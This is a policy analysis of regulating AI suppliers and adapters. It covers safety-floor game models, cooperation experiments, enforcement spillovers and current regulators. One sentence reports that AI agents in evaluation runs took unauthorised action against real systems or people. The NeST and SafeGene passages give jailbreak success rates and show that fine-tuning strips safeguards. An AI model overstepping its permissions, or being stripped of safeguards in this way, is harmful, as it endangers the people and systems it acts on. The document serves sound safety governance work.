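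The range of harmful floors widens as the supplier's share grows. In the example, only floors between 0.90 and 1.0 would do harm if the supplier took 20% of the revenue, but the range would run from about 0.61 to 1.0 if it took 80%. A rule that applies only to adapters is therefore riskier when the supplier is powerful. The harmful range is also just below current practice, where a cautious body might set its first rule to avoid opposition.

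A weak floor on the adapter can displace the supplier's safety investment only if the supplier was already investing voluntarily. If customers would not pay to avoid a certain danger, the supplier may have done little about it. The floor would then displace little, but the adapter would bear nearly all the cost of compliance.

Laufer and colleagues also simulated a version in which firms invest in both safety and performance, solving 49,686 games with different floors and revenue shares. Floors again did harm when they were set slightly below the unregulated safety level and applied mainly to the adapter. In another example with three adapters, a floor on the adapters alone reduced total safety and made two of the three products less safe. Adding a lower floor for the supplier prevented this without reducing performance.

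### Floors that benefit both firms

Floors on both firms can also leave both better off. In the last row of the table, each firm contributes 1.0, final safety doubles and both profits rise from 0.75 to 1.00. The firms could not reach this result through promises alone. Once the supplier had provided 1.0, the adapter could earn 1.25 by adding only 0.5, instead of 1.00 by keeping its promise. That would leave the supplier with 0.50, so it would not provide 1.0 in the first place.

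A binding rule removes that temptation. Laufer and colleagues prove that such floors exist whenever both firms share the revenue. If the body starts from the unregulated levels and raises the supplier's contribution by a small amount and final safety by twice that amount, both firms gain. They suggest this may help explain why some firms ask for regulation.

A floor on only one firm works less well. In the example, a supplier floor raises final safety by as much as it raises the supplier's contribution, but the supplier withdraws once its floor exceeds about 1.37, so final safety can't rise above about 1.87 this way. An adapter floor of 2.0 brings final safety to 2.0, but the supplier takes all the profit. In the model, the adapter stays because it just breaks even, though a real firm would probably look for other business.

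### What bargaining changes

The example above fixes the revenue shares, but Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over them after the regulator announces the floors. In their example, revenue is 1 per unit, and without regulation each firm contributes 0.25, for a final level of 0.5. They then set a floor of 0.49 for the adapter and assume the firms choose the shares that maximise their joint profit.

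The supplier's share rises from 0.5 to 0.8775. The supplier still invests 0.245, almost as much as before, because an adapter with such a small share would withdraw if it had to do more than half the work. Bargaining preserves most of the supplier's contribution, but final safety still falls to the floor of 0.49, and the adapter makes no profit.

Other bargaining rules, including one meant to equalise the firms' profits, also produced harm in the simulations. The effect may be slight when firms maximise joint profit. In the version with performance, one of the paper's plots shows harm under that rule and another does not.

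### A market where weak floors do no harm

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) reaches a different conclusion about weak floors. His game has one supplier and several adapters that sell competing products. The adapters lose reputation or face penalties when accidents happen, such as a chatbot giving bad advice. The supplier invests in safety first, the firms then bargain over access fees, and each adapter decides how much safety training to add before competing for customers.

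If the supplier trains on $n$ units of safety data and an adapter adds $k$ units of its own, the adapter's product has an effective safety level of $k+n^{\rho}$. The exponent $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 because the supplier's data suits the adapter's task less well than the adapter's own. Each extra unit prevents fewer accidents than the last, so the adapter has a target level $K$ beyond which further training does not pay. It adds whatever is missing:

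$$k=\max(0,\;K-n^{\rho})$$

Suppose ten adapters each have a target of 10, $\rho$ is one half and a unit of data costs 1. If the supplier can recover half of what it saves the adapters, it does best with 6.25 units. This gives each product a safety level of 2.5, and each adapter adds the remaining 7.5. With 25 units, the supplier's contribution would rise to 5. The extra data would cost the supplier 18.75 and save the adapters 25 in total, but its fees would rise by only 12.5, so it doesn't make the investment.

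This is the underinvestment that Tsoy warns of. As long as the adapters make up the difference, underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the product less safe, since the final level is 10 in both cases. If the supplier did so much that the adapters added nothing, any shortfall in its investment would also reduce final safety.

A floor of 9 on the adapters changes nothing, because they already reach 10. A floor of 12 makes each of them add 9.5, and the supplier invests as much as before. Tsoy proves that floors on adapters never reduce the supplier's investment, and that floors on the supplier never reduce the combined level. However, strict floors can make adapters give up using the model or force the supplier out of the market.

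A moderate minimum requirement for the supplier improves safety less here than in the other game. If the body required 25 units, each adapter would cut its own contribution from 7.5 to 5, and final safety would stay at 10. The industry would save money, but the product would become safer only if the requirement exceeded 100 units.

### Why the two games disagree

Tsoy says the difference arises because the earlier game uses quadratic costs and does not model competition and bargaining directly. Judging from the formulas, the difference seems to depend on how adapters respond to the supplier and when the firms settle the price.

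In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated adapter adds a fixed amount of safety, so if the supplier does less, final safety falls and the supplier loses revenue. A safety floor forces the adapter to make up the shortfall, which gives the supplier a new opportunity to save money by doing less. In Tsoy's model, adapters make up the shortfall even without a floor, so a weak floor gives the supplier no new reason to cut back.

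When the firms set the price determines who pays if the supplier does less work. If they fix their shares before the supplier invests, the supplier keeps its full share and the adapter pays for the extra work. If they agree on a fee after the supplier has invested, an adapter with more work left to do will pay a lower fee.

This change in timing alone removes the harm in the worked example. Suppose that, after the supplier has invested, the two developers agree that the adapter will keep the revenue and pay the supplier half of the gain from using the model. Without a floor, the supplier provides 0.5, final safety is 1.5 and the supplier earns 0.75. With an adapter floor of 1.4, the supplier would earn only 0.42 by providing nothing, so it would still provide 0.5.

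Competition between adapters seems less important to this dispute. In Tsoy's approximation, an adapter chooses its safety investment regardless of what its rivals invest, and a single adapter would fill the gap in the same way. Competition mainly pushes adapters to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit.

Both papers are theoretical, so an outside body would need data to decide which game is closer to its own market:

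- When a supplier releases a model with weaker safeguards, do adapters spend more on safety? Tsoy's game predicts that they will, while the other predicts no change unless a floor forces them to.
- Do contracts fix the supplier's share before it builds the model, or do the firms renegotiate once they can test it?
- After a rule for adapters takes effect, do suppliers serving the regulated industry reduce their safety work compared with suppliers serving others? The most informative cases would be rules set slightly below existing practice.

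### Dangers that both games leave out

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and models smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows. Adapters try to prevent these errors because they bear the losses. A catastrophe could cost far more than an adapter owns, and much of the harm could fall on people who never bought its product. Adapters would then have less reason to make up for a careless supplier, so a body concerned with catastrophes can't rely on Tsoy's finding that weak floors are harmless. The other game doesn't show what would happen in a catastrophe either, since it treats safety as a quality that customers pay for. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which is least realistic where there are thousands of adapters.

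In both games, adapters can add safety but never remove it, whereas tests on real models show that adaptation can also remove it. In *NeST* (2026), attacks meant to draw out harmful answers succeeded 44.5% of the time on average against the original models, and 53.8% of the time against ten versions adapted from them. *SafeGene* (2026) found that adaptation often weakened safety across five families of models. Unsafe products could therefore reach customers even if the supplier meets its floor.

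Some of this damage may take little effort to repair. The method in *NeST* reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against the adapted models to 0.8%, and the one in *SafeGene* reduced it from about 40% to 28% with almost no change in accuracy on the adapters' tasks. Both methods reuse safety components across models, so a rule could require suppliers to provide the repair and adapters to apply it and test the result. But these figures come from the papers that introduced the methods, and a determined adapter could leave the repair out.

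### Choosing whom to regulate

When a few firms supply many adapters, it makes sense to start with rules for suppliers. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) expect that suppliers will have to take responsibility for some of the risks from adaptation, for example by building in safeguards or restricting certain changes. Suppliers usually have more resources than adapters, and supervising them takes far fewer inspections. But suppliers can't foresee every modification, and they might respond to strict rules by blocking useful ones. A body with powers over suppliers alone also couldn't act directly against an adapter if a supplier's safeguards failed.

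Regulating only the adapters makes most sense when the danger comes from a particular use, such as medical advice, and the general model contributes little to it. The body should then set the floor clearly above the safety level adapters already achieve, because a floor slightly below that level could backfire. It must also check that adapters can afford to comply, especially where one supplier takes most of the revenue.

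The body should regulate both the supplier and the adapter if adaptation can undo the supplier's work, or if the body doesn't know how the supplier would react to a rule for adapters. Setting a minimum for the supplier at about the current level of safety is a low-risk precaution. In Laufer and colleagues' game, it prevents the supplier from leaving all the work to the adapter, and in Tsoy's it changes nothing. Raising the minimum further is a separate decision, because that would improve safety in one game but might only shift work between firms in the other.

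Regulators can cover both suppliers and adapters without giving every adapter the same duties. Williams and colleagues propose binding rules only for adapters that could still raise risk to an unacceptable level despite the supplier's safeguards. Such an adapter might have to test its modified model for dangerous new capabilities and report incidents. It may know too little about the underlying model to do this well, so the supplier would have to share information. For other adapters, they recommend voluntary guidance, which avoids burdening small firms whose changes pose little danger.

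Liability for accidents raises the same choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a principle from the economics of accident law that if several parties can reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability is likely to invest too little in reducing it. But in an extension of Tsoy's game, dividing existing liability between the supplier and the adapters changes only the access fee, because the supplier passes its share on to the adapters. That result assumes the firms can bargain over both the fee and the adapter's safety work.

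An adapter that downloads an open model may have no contract with its supplier and pay no fee. The supplier then gains nothing through revenue sharing or bargaining from making the model safer, which strengthens the case for regulating the supplier directly. The supplier also can't recall copies that adapters have already downloaded, so the body would have to apply its requirements before release.

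## Testing the plan against how people behave

In the simulations, developers copy whoever earns more, and in the economic models, each developer works out its best reply to the others. Experiments can test whether people do either. Field studies of enforcement can show whether compliance spreads to people and firms that the authorities never contacted.

### An AI race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for the race experiment introduced earlier, and 340 finished it. Each participant played a company racing against one rival. After every round, they saw what the rival had chosen and how far it had advanced. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each additional round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

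In each round, the two players earned 1 unit each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player who had advanced further at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Players who made unsafe choices risked losing everything they had earned in the race, but only if they won or tied. The risk was the share of their choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had made unsafe choices half the time faced a 30% risk.

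A player who was always safe could expect 59 units against a rival who was also always safe, and 5.4 against one who was always unsafe. An unsafe player's prospects depended on the maximum risk:

| Maximum risk | Always unsafe, against a safe rival | Always unsafe, against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
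| 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% cut an unsafe player's expected earnings by three-quarters, yet participants chose unsafe development about as often. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that the higher risk would make people safer. They had also predicted that a participant's taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would affect how often they chose unsafe development, but the data did not support either prediction.

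Participants in the 10% group were unsafe about eight percentage points more often than the others, which suggests that risk does matter at the low end. But the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and its members differed from the rest. About 69% were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

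### What came before an unsafe choice

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. They used a logistic regression, in which a coefficient $b$ multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by $e^b$. Their fullest version gives these estimates:

| Situation | Coefficient | Odds of an unsafe choice multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
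| Rival was unsafe in the last round, participant was safe | 0.607 | 1.83 |
| Each step ahead, after both were safe | −0.296 | 0.74 |
| Each step ahead, after only the participant was unsafe | 0.170 | 1.19 |
| Participant was unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | 1.24 |

The rival's last move had the clearest effect on whether a participant chose the unsafe move. A participant with a 50% chance of choosing it after the rival played safe would have a 65% chance after the rival played unsafe. The effect was weaker in the preregistered analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline. The coefficient was 0.282, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Some of the larger effect may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than one player's reaction to the other.

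The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had been safe, being one step behind would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 57%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out participants' first-round choices. After a participant's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to be unsafe again.

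The rules of the game may also explain why players who were behind took more risks. An unsafe choice paid 1.4 units more per round whatever the rival did, and a player who expected to lose could take the extra money without risking a setback. Real development is different because a laboratory in second place can still cause an accident.

All the measured influences together explained little of the variation in choices. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that the estimates don't establish cause and effect, because each choice depended on everything the two players had done before.

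### How well an imitation model fits

To interpret these patterns, the researchers built a model in which players copy successful strategies. The strategies include always playing safe, always playing unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. The copier that starts unsafe exploits a rival who always plays safe. It takes one shortcut in the first round, stays safe from then on and wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, it has a 10% risk of a setback and earns about 99 units on average.

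A firm that is bound to act safely whatever its rivals do could lose to a competitor in the same way. The network simulations of bound firms leave out this possibility because every developer in them is either always safe or always unsafe.

The fitted model gives slight support for the idea that people copy high earners. It matched the direction of the differences between the three groups, but with very weak imitation ($\beta$ = 0.01) and with players trying a random strategy in 5% of updates. At that $\beta$, a player who compares their strategy with one that earns 50 units more switches 62% of the time, compared with 50% when the two earn the same. The researchers also judged the fit on just three figures, the typical share of unsafe choices in each group.

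### What an outside body could take from the race experiment

If firms behaved like these participants, raising an unsafe firm's private risk might achieve less than changing what its rivals do or are seen to do. An outside body could, for example, verify leading developers' precautions and publish the results, so that no firm cut corners just because it suspected others of doing so. It could also try to narrow the gaps between competitors, perhaps by delaying a firm that gained its lead through shortcuts, although the evidence for that is weaker.

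This inference comes from pairs of individuals playing for a few pounds, not from firms in a network. The experiment didn't test any intervention, and every participant saw their rival's moves, so it can't show what publicity would add. It also isn't good evidence against fines, because the setback came only at the end of the race and only to players who won or tied, whereas an outside body can fine an unsafe developer in any round, whether or not that developer is winning.

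### People on networks with hubs

Participants in the race experiment had only one rival each. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on what happens when people have unequal numbers of ties. The researchers recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 Spanish schools. They placed 625 on a square lattice, with four neighbours each, and 604 on an uneven network, with between two and 16 neighbours each.

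In every round, each student chose to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all their neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 each. A defector earned 10 from each neighbour who cooperated, and no one earned anything from a neighbour who defected. The students played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 in which the researchers reshuffled the neighbours every time.

Cooperation followed almost the same path on both networks, falling from about 60% to about 40% and then more slowly to around 30%. Simulations had predicted much more cooperation on the uneven network. Students with many neighbours did not cooperate noticeably more or less than the rest, but there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

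In the simulations, unequal ties help because a safe hub's neighbours see that it earns more and copy it. The students' choices conflict with that assumption. The students could see what their neighbours had earned, but their next move depended on what their neighbours had done, and differences in earnings did not predict it. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had also cooperated. Those who had just defected hardly responded to their neighbours, or even took advantage of them.

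However, the screen showed earnings per tie, not total earnings. Cheating paid 1.43 times as much as mutual cooperation, above the 1.2 ratio at which cooperation almost disappeared in Szolnoki and colleagues' simulations with averaged payoffs. The low level of cooperation is therefore roughly what an imitation model based on averages would predict. The stronger evidence against imitation is that the students' choices did not follow even the earnings they could see.

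### Why the number of ties can stop mattering

*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted this result by replacing imitation with the behaviour people had shown in earlier experiments. In that model, very different networks all produced the same level of cooperation as a well-mixed population.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a person who has just cooperated does so again with probability $0.36+0.5f$, where $f$ is the share of their neighbours who cooperated. A person who has just defected cooperates with probability 0.21. If people's neighbours are typical of the population, the share of cooperators $x$ settles where

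$$x = x(0.36+0.5x)+(1-x)\,0.21$$

The solution is 30%. The values 0.36, 0.5 and 0.21 are illustrative and just reproduce the students' level of cooperation. The number of ties does not appear in the equation, so a person with 50 neighbours, half of them cooperating, behaves the same way as a person with two neighbours, one of them cooperating.

Binding a hub could still help under this rule, but for a different reason than in the simulations. A partner tied only to the hub would cooperate about 30% of the time if the hub behaved like everyone else, and 60% of the time if the hub always cooperated. For a partner with nine other ties, the increase would be only from 30% to about 32%.

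The hub's earnings do not affect these figures. In the earlier star example, a hub with nine unsafe partners needed a payment of more than 59.4 per round before they would copy it. If firms respond to conduct instead of earnings, that payment has no effect on the partners, and the body would do better to spend the money on binding more firms or making their precautions visible. It should also expect the largest response from partners with few other ties. No experiment described here bound a hub to cooperate, so this part of the argument is still theoretical.

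### When fixed ties helped

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argue that most earlier experiments had found no benefit from networks because they used the wrong payoffs. They arranged people in a ring, each with the same number of neighbours, $k$. A cooperator paid 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received a benefit of 20, 40 or 60 points. Theory predicted that cooperation would last only if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeded the number of neighbours:

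$$\frac{b}{c} > k$$

When this condition holds, a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to gain more points than they give up. With four neighbours, a cooperator gives up 40 points and gains 60 from one cooperating neighbour. With six neighbours, they give up 60 points, so one cooperating neighbour only lets them break even.

In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds with two neighbours each, and the benefit of cooperating was six times its cost. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed but declined when the researchers reshuffled them every round. A second experiment tested nine combinations of benefit and number of neighbours with 1,163 people, including those in reshuffled groups. Cooperation held steady when the ratio of benefit to cost exceeded the number of neighbours and kept falling otherwise. In the successful groups, cooperators ended up next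 to one another, so defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

Participants in these experiments saw their neighbours' total earnings, and Rand and colleagues suggest that people may pay attention to earnings when they have that information. But the theory's success doesn't prove that people were imitating high earners, because someone who kept cooperating as long as they didn't lose by it would also cooperate under this condition.

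By this standard, the students in Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment should have kept cooperating, since their payoffs gave a ratio of 5.67 and they had four neighbours on the lattice and an average of just over three on the other network. Rand and colleagues point out that each network was run only once, giving two independent results, and that school students may have experimented more than older players. This weakens the case against network effects, but it is not evidence for hubs, because everyone in the ring experiments had the same number of ties.

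The early race would mostly fail the same test. Rand and colleagues give a version of the ratio for any Prisoner's Dilemma, using the payoffs defined earlier:

$$\frac{P+S-R-T}{R+S-P-T}$$

In the early-race example, with a disaster risk of one half, the ratio is 1.42, which is too low even for developers with two neighbours each. It rises with the disaster risk, but only to about 3.1 at a risk of two-thirds, where the race stops being a Prisoner's Dilemma. For developers with four neighbours each, as on the lattice, the ratio would be too low throughout that range. This agrees with the race simulations, in which the lattice made almost no difference.

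Random experimentation also affects how long cooperation lasts. Even when conditions favoured cooperation, about 5% of cooperators whose neighbours were all cooperating switched to defection in the next round, and 14% did when conditions were unfavourable. This is another reason to doubt that a single bound hub could keep an entire industry safe in a late race.

*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review of this literature, concludes that whether a network helps or hinders cooperation depends on how people revise their behaviour. Nobody has measured how AI developers revise theirs. Companies may watch one another's revenue more closely than students watch one another's points, but a rival's releases may be easier to see than what it earned from cutting corners.

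### When people can choose their partners

In all of these experiments, the researchers fixed or reshuffled the ties. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) reports an experiment in which people could change their own ties. When they could do so often, cooperation stayed high, because people dropped defectors and formed ties with cooperators.

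An outsider can encourage people to change their ties. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, groups began with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%. Over 15 rounds, the rate fell to 42.8% in groups with fixed ties and to 57.0% in groups that received random recommendations about which ties to change. The random recommendations may have helped by giving people a chance to leave defectors.

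An outside body could use this mechanism for some of the ties on the earlier map of AI firms. If it published reliable safety records, investors, cloud providers and business customers could move away from unsafe developers. But a developer can't choose who competes with it, so the ties that create the race would remain.

Firms may also be less likely to follow a good example when they can freely change partners. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* found that both cooperative and selfish behaviour spread between neighbours when ties were relatively fixed. When people had more control over their ties, selfish behaviour still spread but cooperative behaviour did not, because people were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did. An outside body may therefore do best to bind a hub as an example where firms are locked into long contracts, and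 to publish safety records where firms can easily leave their partners.

### Enforcement that spreads beyond its targets

Laboratory players choose between abstract options for small sums, but *Compliance Behavior in Networks* (Drago, Mengel and Traxler, 2020) studied compliance with an actual law. A field experiment in Austria randomly varied the content of letters sent to households suspected of not paying their television licence fee. The researchers then looked for effects on neighbouring households outside the experiment, in networks covering more than 500,000 households.

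Households that received no letter became more likely to start paying when their neighbours were sent letters. The effect was concentrated among close neighbours and was larger when the household that received the letter had higher diffusion centrality. Diffusion centrality measures how widely news from a household would spread if each neighbour passed it on with some probability for a limited number of steps. It resembles the Bonacich centrality used to find key players, but ignores very long paths.

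This is the closest field evidence for starting with well-connected targets. It also suggests that targets should not be too close together, because the effect on other households was smaller in areas where many households had received the same treatment. The early-race simulations instead suggest placing targets close together, because a firm that has just turned safe is more likely to stay safe if it is tied to several bound hubs.

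A household that pays its licence fee loses nothing if its neighbour keeps evading, and may only need to hear that the authorities are checking. A developer, however, can lose the race if it takes precautions and a rival doesn't. News of enforcement can spread easily between neighbours in both cases, but developers may not act on it even if households do.

Pollution control offers closer evidence on how firms behave. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, estimated that one additional fine for water pollution reduced the rate of violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. The fine deterred other plants in the state almost as much as it deterred the plant that paid it.

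Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. When it fines one plant, other plants conclude that they are more likely to be fined too. The effect therefore depends on the plants sharing a regulator, not on ties between them. All the leading AI developers would hear about a large public fine, so a body trying to deter them might not need to start with a hub. But a developer outside the body's jurisdiction would have little reason to change its expectations.

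Competition could strengthen or weaken this effect. *Enforcement spillovers* (Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack, 2018) draws lessons from strategic interactions in both regulation and product markets. In the early-race example, where precautions are complements, a fine that makes one developer safe also weakens its rival's incentive to be unsafe. In the late race with a disaster risk of 0.1, where precautions are substitutes, a fine on one developer could make its competitors less careful, unless they also came to expect fines.

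## Which outside bodies could carry it out

To carry out the whole plan, an outside body would have to see the ties between developers, inspect their work, pay or fine them, bind the firms it chooses and act across borders. No existing organisation can do all of this. The table compares several that can do part of it, two diplomatic forums and one proposed organisation:

| Body | See ties | Inspect | Pay | Fine | Bind chosen firms | Reach across borders |
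|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | partly, through information requests | yes, including models | no | up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | by type of model | any firm offering models in the EU |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | yes, in deals it studies | documents and testimony | no | mainly for breaking an earlier order | yes, after unlawful conduct | firms doing business in the US |
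| US Department of Commerce | sales of controlled chips | how buyers use them | no | for export violations | through export licences | wherever the chips go |
| National AI safety institutes | no | models, usually by agreement | no | no | no | they share methods |
| United Nations panel and dialogue | no | no | no | no | no | nearly all states, for discussion |
| US-China dialogue | no | no | no | no | no | two governments |
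| Proposed International AI Organization | no | states' rules, not firms | no | no, but members restrict trade | no | yes, through trade |

None of these bodies appears to pay developers for taking precautions, though any government could do so through grants or purchasing contracts.

### The European Commission

The European Commission comes closest to the outside body in the models. It has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

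Developers of these models must generally document them and tell the firms that adapt them what the models can and can't do. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm, must also test them with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that releasing a model under an open licence does not automatically exempt its developer. The Act excuses some open models from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. The rules can therefore apply to a company like Alibaba, which had no investment ties on the earlier map but makes open models that many others build on. Developers have a transitional period for models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025.

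The Commission first used its powers in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and sent a separate set of information requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, and Arab 48 reports that the Commission also wrote to Chinese companies.

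These requests may not have obliged anyone to answer. Mondaq describes information requests under the Act as legally binding, but the letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. For some other AI systems under the Act, a simple request creates no duty to reply, although a misleading reply can lead to a fine. If the Commission's AI Office finds the information on a general-purpose model insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself.

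This fine grows with the firm, as a fine on hubs must, but it may still be too small in an early race. In the earlier example, a hub with nine safe partners gains about 221 per round by dropping its precautions, a third of the 680 it would then earn. A maximum fine of 3% would be about a tenth of that gain, even if inspectors caught every violation. The comparison is rough because payoffs in the model are not turnover.

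Restricting access to the market could be a stronger deterrent, because it can take away part of the prize. Suppose the body catches every violation and excludes the developer from markets that provide a share $m$ of its earnings. With a disaster risk of one half, a developer facing a safe rival stays safe only if

$$(1-m) \times 75.6 < 51$$

This requires $m$ to be at least 33%. Making safety risk-dominant requires about 54%. So in this example, a body that controls less than a third of a developer's earnings can't keep it safe by excluding it from the market, however good its inspectors are. The EU's leverage depends on how much of the eventual prize a developer expects to win there.

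### The United States and the voluntary accord

The United States has more direct power over most of the leading developers, which have their headquarters there, but its federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Under the accord, each company is to:

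- monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unexpected behaviour during training and use
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- bring in an external auditor or evaluator to check it independently
- give an independent committee of its board the job of making sure that problems are fixed

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an independent auditor or require companies to publish the results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

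The accord covers a well-chosen group of firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, the three with the most investment ties on the earlier map. Every investment on that map involves at least one signatory. But Microsoft and Amazon, which supply cloud computing to both OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign, and neither did Alibaba.

The accord imposes no penalty on members who cheat. In the early-race example, an expected penalty of at least 24.6 per round was necessary to stop members of a voluntary agreement from cheating. Anthropic has separately pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI has said it will do the same. Evaluators who work there every day might notice more than a visiting auditor, but a pledge alone doesn't give them the power to stop a release.

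The FTC might be able to supply part of the missing sanction. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices and is expected to demand documents and executives' testimony. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might be deceiving its customers, depending on how it worded the promise. FTC cases often end in an order that binds one named company for years, which is the nearest existing US equivalent to binding a chosen hub. However, the FTC needs evidence of unlawful conduct first, so it can't bind a firm just because others are likely to copy it.

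Congress could create a body with wider powers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a permanent AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A year-long violation could therefore cost a company about $91 million. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would exceed that for any company with a turnover above about $3 billion.

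The US government has shown that it can force a developer to act quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of how export controls spread from chips to AI models, describes a company that couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off the affected models for everyone. The company restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter guardrails. But export law exists to keep technology from foreign users, and a government would probably need new legal authority to use it to enforce precautions at home.

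### Institutes and diplomatic channels

Several countries have national institutes that test advanced models and cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 one of them, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported 19 cases across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer, and found that almost every evaluation body there lacked the power to act on its findings. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

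Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test models before release, under voluntary arrangements with developers. Schwab and colleagues cite complaints that access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. METR also has a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. The contract combines an evaluator's expertise with a regulator's legal power, and other governments could copy it.

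The United Nations has wide membership but no authority over developers. In 2025 its General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to assess evidence about AI. It also set up a regular dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern AI. The panel could give states a common estimate of disaster risk, which is a necessary input to the race model and which developers have reasons to distort. The panel can't inspect laboratories or order them to take precautions.

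The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold their own dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging these methods would help each government supervise its own developers but would not bind any company.

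The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. They also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had issued rules restricting remote access to some advanced chips and servers.

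### Why laws pick out large firms instead of connected ones

The laws described here select firms by measures such as training computation and revenue, not by their ties to other developers. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ calculations. California's Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, and South Korea also uses a computing threshold.

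Size is easier to measure than influence, and a company with high revenue usually has many customers and partners. But a size threshold doesn't distinguish among the firms above it. On the earlier map, Anthropic had four investment ties and Meta had one, yet a law that covers both gives a regulator no reason to start with Anthropic. A rule about training also doesn't cover a company that supplies chips or cloud computing to many developers, unless that company trains a large model itself.

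Smaller developers can have important ties too. Schwab and colleagues judge from published estimates that the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere fall below California's computing threshold. Nvidia has invested in Mistral, and other firms can build on the models Mistral releases.

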